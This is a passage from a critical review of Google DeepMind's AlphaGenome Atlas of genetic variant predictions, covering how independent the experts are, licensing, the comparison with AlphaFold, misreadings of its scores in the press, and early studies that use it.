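| Julia Zeitlinger | Stowers Institute | Contributor; worked on the motifs |
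| Greg Findlay | Francis Crick Institute | Probably gave support or feedback |
| Ewan Birney | EMBL's European Bioinformatics Institute | Not a listed contributor, but his institute runs the AlphaFold Database with Google DeepMind |
| Jonathan Sebat | University of California, San Diego | None listed |
| Author of the Switzerland Omics review | Genomics website | None listed |

Kahn says Google DeepMind supplied Hawkes's comment about using the Atlas to "shrink the haystack". He also quotes a statement from Birney but does not say where it came from.

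Findlay's independence is less clear. Live Science's *Google DeepMind's latest AI tool promises a new era for genetics research* (2026) quotes him as saying the Atlas "looks like a great resource" and describes him as not involved. But Google DeepMind thanks a Greg Findlay for support or feedback. This is probably the same person, since his laboratory specialises in saturation genome editing, the method behind ten of the AVI tests. Giving feedback is a much weaker tie than authorship, but it still falls short of complete independence. Google DeepMind also thanks Anshul Kundaje and Daniel MacArthur, so some of the specialists best placed to judge the Atlas had already been in contact with its makers.

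Other material mainly introduced the Atlas. FEBS Network's *How AI is mapping the impact of every possible single-letter change* invited biochemists to explore how the Atlas could support their research. In November, *How genome mapping can help researchers better understand disease* (Lanquist, 2026) presented a Google DeepMind scientist's explanation on Google's own blog.

### Saved computing and open access

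Sebat, a psychiatric geneticist, gave the clearest outside endorsement. He told Scientific American that the Atlas would simplify his laboratory's work because "we don't actually have to compute anything".

Without the Atlas, a single H100 chip taking one second per variant would need about 52 days to score a patient's 4.5 million variants. Most laboratories would discard the common variants first, but scoring even 100,000 remaining ones would take more than a day. Sebat was praising the convenience of the Atlas, which doesn't make its predictions more accurate. He also said that his team could look up "everything", but the Atlas doesn't cover long deletions and duplications, which he has studied in people with autism in some of his best-known research.

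About 9,000 researchers had used AlphaGenome's API before the Atlas came out, according to Wheatley, who attributes the low number to the need to write code. That is plausible, since AlphaFold has a website that anyone can search and has had millions of users, though many more biologists need the shape of a protein than need to interpret a non-coding variant. Wheatley dates AlphaGenome's launch to January 2026, when the *Nature* paper came out, but researchers had access from June 2025, so the 9,000 users accumulated over more than a year.

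Birney told Kahn that his institute was working to add the AVI score to Ensembl's Variant Effect Predictor, but gave no date. Many laboratories already run that program on every genome they sequence, so the addition would let them get AVI scores without visiting the Atlas.

Birney added that such tools "reach their full value when they're open". The Atlas is only partly open, because its terms exclude commercial and clinical use, and Ensembl's program is also used by companies and hospitals. AVI scores could be made available in the same way as those from CADD, which is also free only for non-commercial use. People who want CADD scores in Ensembl's program can download the file themselves and accept CADD's terms. This arrangement would help academic researchers, but commercial and clinical users would still be excluded.

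### The comparison with AlphaFold

Wheatley and Scientific American both repeated Google DeepMind's comparison of the Atlas with the AlphaFold Database. The two resources are similar in form, since both are searchable collections of predictions made in advance.

Scientific American calls the Atlas "far less accurate" than AlphaFold's database, and Avsec himself told reporters that its predictions were less accurate overall. No single measure of accuracy covers both, because researchers can check a predicted protein structure by measuring how far each atom is from its true position, whereas a variant has thousands of predicted effects, most of which no laboratory has measured.

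AlphaFold also had a public test that the Atlas lacks. In 2020 its second version won CASP, a contest in which teams predict the shapes of proteins that laboratories have determined but not yet published. Its predictions were often about as accurate as the experiments, so biologists had good reason to trust AlphaFold's database when it opened the following year. That database also gives a confidence estimate for each part of a structure. The Atlas's AVI and quantile scores measure how unusual a predicted effect is, not how likely the prediction is to be right.

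According to Kahn, Avsec replied that the predictions are "accurate enough to really point us in the right direction" for further studies, but that researchers shouldn't treat them as "the universal truth". They did so in the *DNM1* case, where the prediction led to an experiment that confirmed it. His claim about accuracy is harder to defend for distant enhancers, where AlphaGenome ranks variants only slightly better than chance.

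The other large difference from AlphaFold's database is the Atlas's stricter commercial licence. According to Scientific American, free access to AlphaFold's database was reportedly a cause of recent upheaval at Google DeepMind, including then-chief Demis Hassabis's move to the parent company, Alphabet. If so, the Atlas's terms may reflect a wider change in company policy.

The Atlas may also become outdated sooner than AlphaFold's database did. Google DeepMind called it "a baseline rather than an endpoint", and two months later had a better model, AlphaGenome 2. Gayoso and colleagues report that the new model identifies twice the share of the variants responsible for differences in gene activity within particular cell types, at a cut-off where 90% of its choices are correct.

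### Calls for more laboratory evidence

The most detailed outside criticism came from Switzerland Omics a day after the release. Its author wants a prospective test that covers several mechanisms and uses suitable cells, miniature organs grown in the laboratory or, where justified, living animals. Researchers would check the direction and size of each predicted change, and the cell type in which it occurs. The author concedes that this would be too much for a typical computational laboratory, but considers it reasonable for Google DeepMind and partners such as the Broad Institute.

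A small test of this kind would leave AlphaGenome's accuracy uncertain. If the model predicted the right direction for seven of ten enhancer variants, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 89%, so it might be no better than guessing. With 70 correct out of 100, the range would narrow to about 60% to 78%. The range of genes and effects tested also matters. The *DNM1* screen, for example, covered one short stretch of one gene and measured only splicing.

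Outside laboratories have already done part of this work, including the neuron study by Salomon's team, in which AlphaGenome did poorly. That result strengthens the case for the test that Switzerland Omics asks for, but doesn't replace it, because the study used a reporter assay and a crude summary of the predictions.

Ben Lehner of the Wellcome Sanger Institute gave a more favourable account in January 2026, when the *Nature* paper on AlphaGenome appeared. He told The Independent that the model performed "very well" when the institute tested it with 500,000 new experiments. That description is hard to compare with other results without a measure of accuracy or a breakdown by type of variant. Lehner's main concern was training data. He considers most existing biological datasets too small and too poorly standardised for AI, and wants new data and the models trained on them to be available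 to everyone.

The Science Media Centre, which collects expert comments for journalists, published similarly mixed opinions on the *Nature* paper. Robert Goldstone, head of genomics at the Francis Crick Institute, called AlphaGenome "a major milestone". Another scientist thought its predictions weren't ready for clinics and that very rare variants remained a problem because there was too little good data on them. The Atlas now scores every rare variant, but it uses the same model, so the shortage of data remains.

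### Common misreadings

The University of Exeter announced that each variant receives a number, and that "the higher this number, the more likely" it is to cause disease. This number, AVI, usually ranks pathogenic variants above benign ones, so the statement is loosely right across many variants. But it is wrong as an explanation of the score, because AVI is a rank, not a probability of disease.

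The Atlas covers both coding and non-coding DNA, but Scientific American wrote that AlphaMissense handles coding DNA and that the Atlas "covers everything else". The same article correctly describes AVI as combining AlphaGenome with AlphaMissense. The error could lead a researcher studying a coding variant to overlook the Atlas and miss an effect on splicing.

In the same article, Avsec suggests that the Atlas may be especially useful for questions involving more than one variant. This makes sense for studies that rank or group many variants, as Hawkes's did, but Avsec's suggestion doesn't mean that the Atlas predicts what two variants do together in one person.

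Live Science describes AlphaGenome as predicting how DNA changes alter "proteins, cells and, ultimately, the human experience". The model predicts molecular measurements, such as the amount of RNA a gene produces, but not symptoms, diseases or traits such as height. Linking a change in RNA to a change in health requires other evidence.

### The first research papers

Around the time of the release, Hawkes began training other researchers at a University of Exeter workshop that included practical sessions with AlphaGenome. The first papers to mention the Atlas appeared soon after the release, and two of them show how differently researchers can use it.

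Lim's September study of ageing, the source of the *FHL2* example, is about epigenetic clocks, which are formulas that estimate a person's age from chemical marks at selected positions in DNA. Lim found that 62.7% of the positions used by 13 clocks had a known genetic influence on the mark in blood, compared with 39.6% of similar positions that the clocks don't use. Some of the difference between two people's estimated ages may therefore be inherited.

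Lim then compared AlphaGenome's predictions for 15 variants linked to the most widely used clock positions with those for 15 similar variants elsewhere. One of ten comparisons had a P value of 0.040, but ten independent tests would produce at least one result that low by chance about a third of the time. None of the comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing. The *FHL2* variant stood out only when Lim ranked the 15 clock-linked variants individually.

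Lim cites the Atlas for its precomputed predictions but doesn't use AVI. That was sensible, because the study started from variants common enough to have a measurable association, and AVI tends to score common variants low. Quantile scores were also of little help because all 15 variants had at least one RNA track with a quantile of 0.95 or more, so Lim ranked them by raw chromatin scores instead.

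In *Unlocking the Regulatory Genome by ARGUS*, a team at Stony Brook University used the Atlas to cross-check its own system of AI agents. An early prototype had shown the need for checks when its language model misclassified a variant as strengthening binding by the protein SP1. The binding probability had fallen about eightfold, from 0.007 for the reference allele to 0.0009 for the alternate, and both values were so low that SP1 probably didn't bind to either. The finished system uses fixed rules for such judgements. An agent that retrieves Atlas scores could make the same mistake if it used only the difference between alleles and not the strength of the signal.

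The team tested its system on rs6983267, a common variant linked to colorectal cancer. For the transcription factor FOXA1, its own model gave a binding probability of 0.995 with either allele, too close to the maximum to reveal a difference. A database combining 15 experiments showed that FOXA1 binds preferentially to the reference allele. Of the four factors the team examined, FOXA1 had the largest predicted change in the Atlas, 0.463 on a base-2 logarithmic scale, equivalent to a 38% rise or a 27% fall. The team reports only the size of the change, so the figure supports a difference in binding but doesn't show whether AlphaGenome predicted more binding to the correct allele.

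For another factor, KLF6, the team's model predicted stronger binding with the alternate allele, while a comparison with known binding sequences suggested weaker binding. The Atlas also predicted weaker binding, with a score of −0.240 in one liver cancer track. No direct experiment was available, and the system gave no verdict. The team plans to add the Atlas's predictions for individual factors as another source of evidence.

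The team is less careful with AVI, calling the variant's score of 0.570 high without saying whether the score is raw or scaled. The number doesn't show that the variant ranks high on either scale. The team may have read it as a point on a scale from 0 to 1, like an AlphaMissense score, where anything above 0.564 counts as likely pathogenic. A low AVI rank wouldn't be surprising for such a common variant and wouldn't contradict the link with cancer. Looking up the change from G to T at position 127,401,060 of chromosome 8 in Google DeepMind's main download file would show which version of the score the team used.
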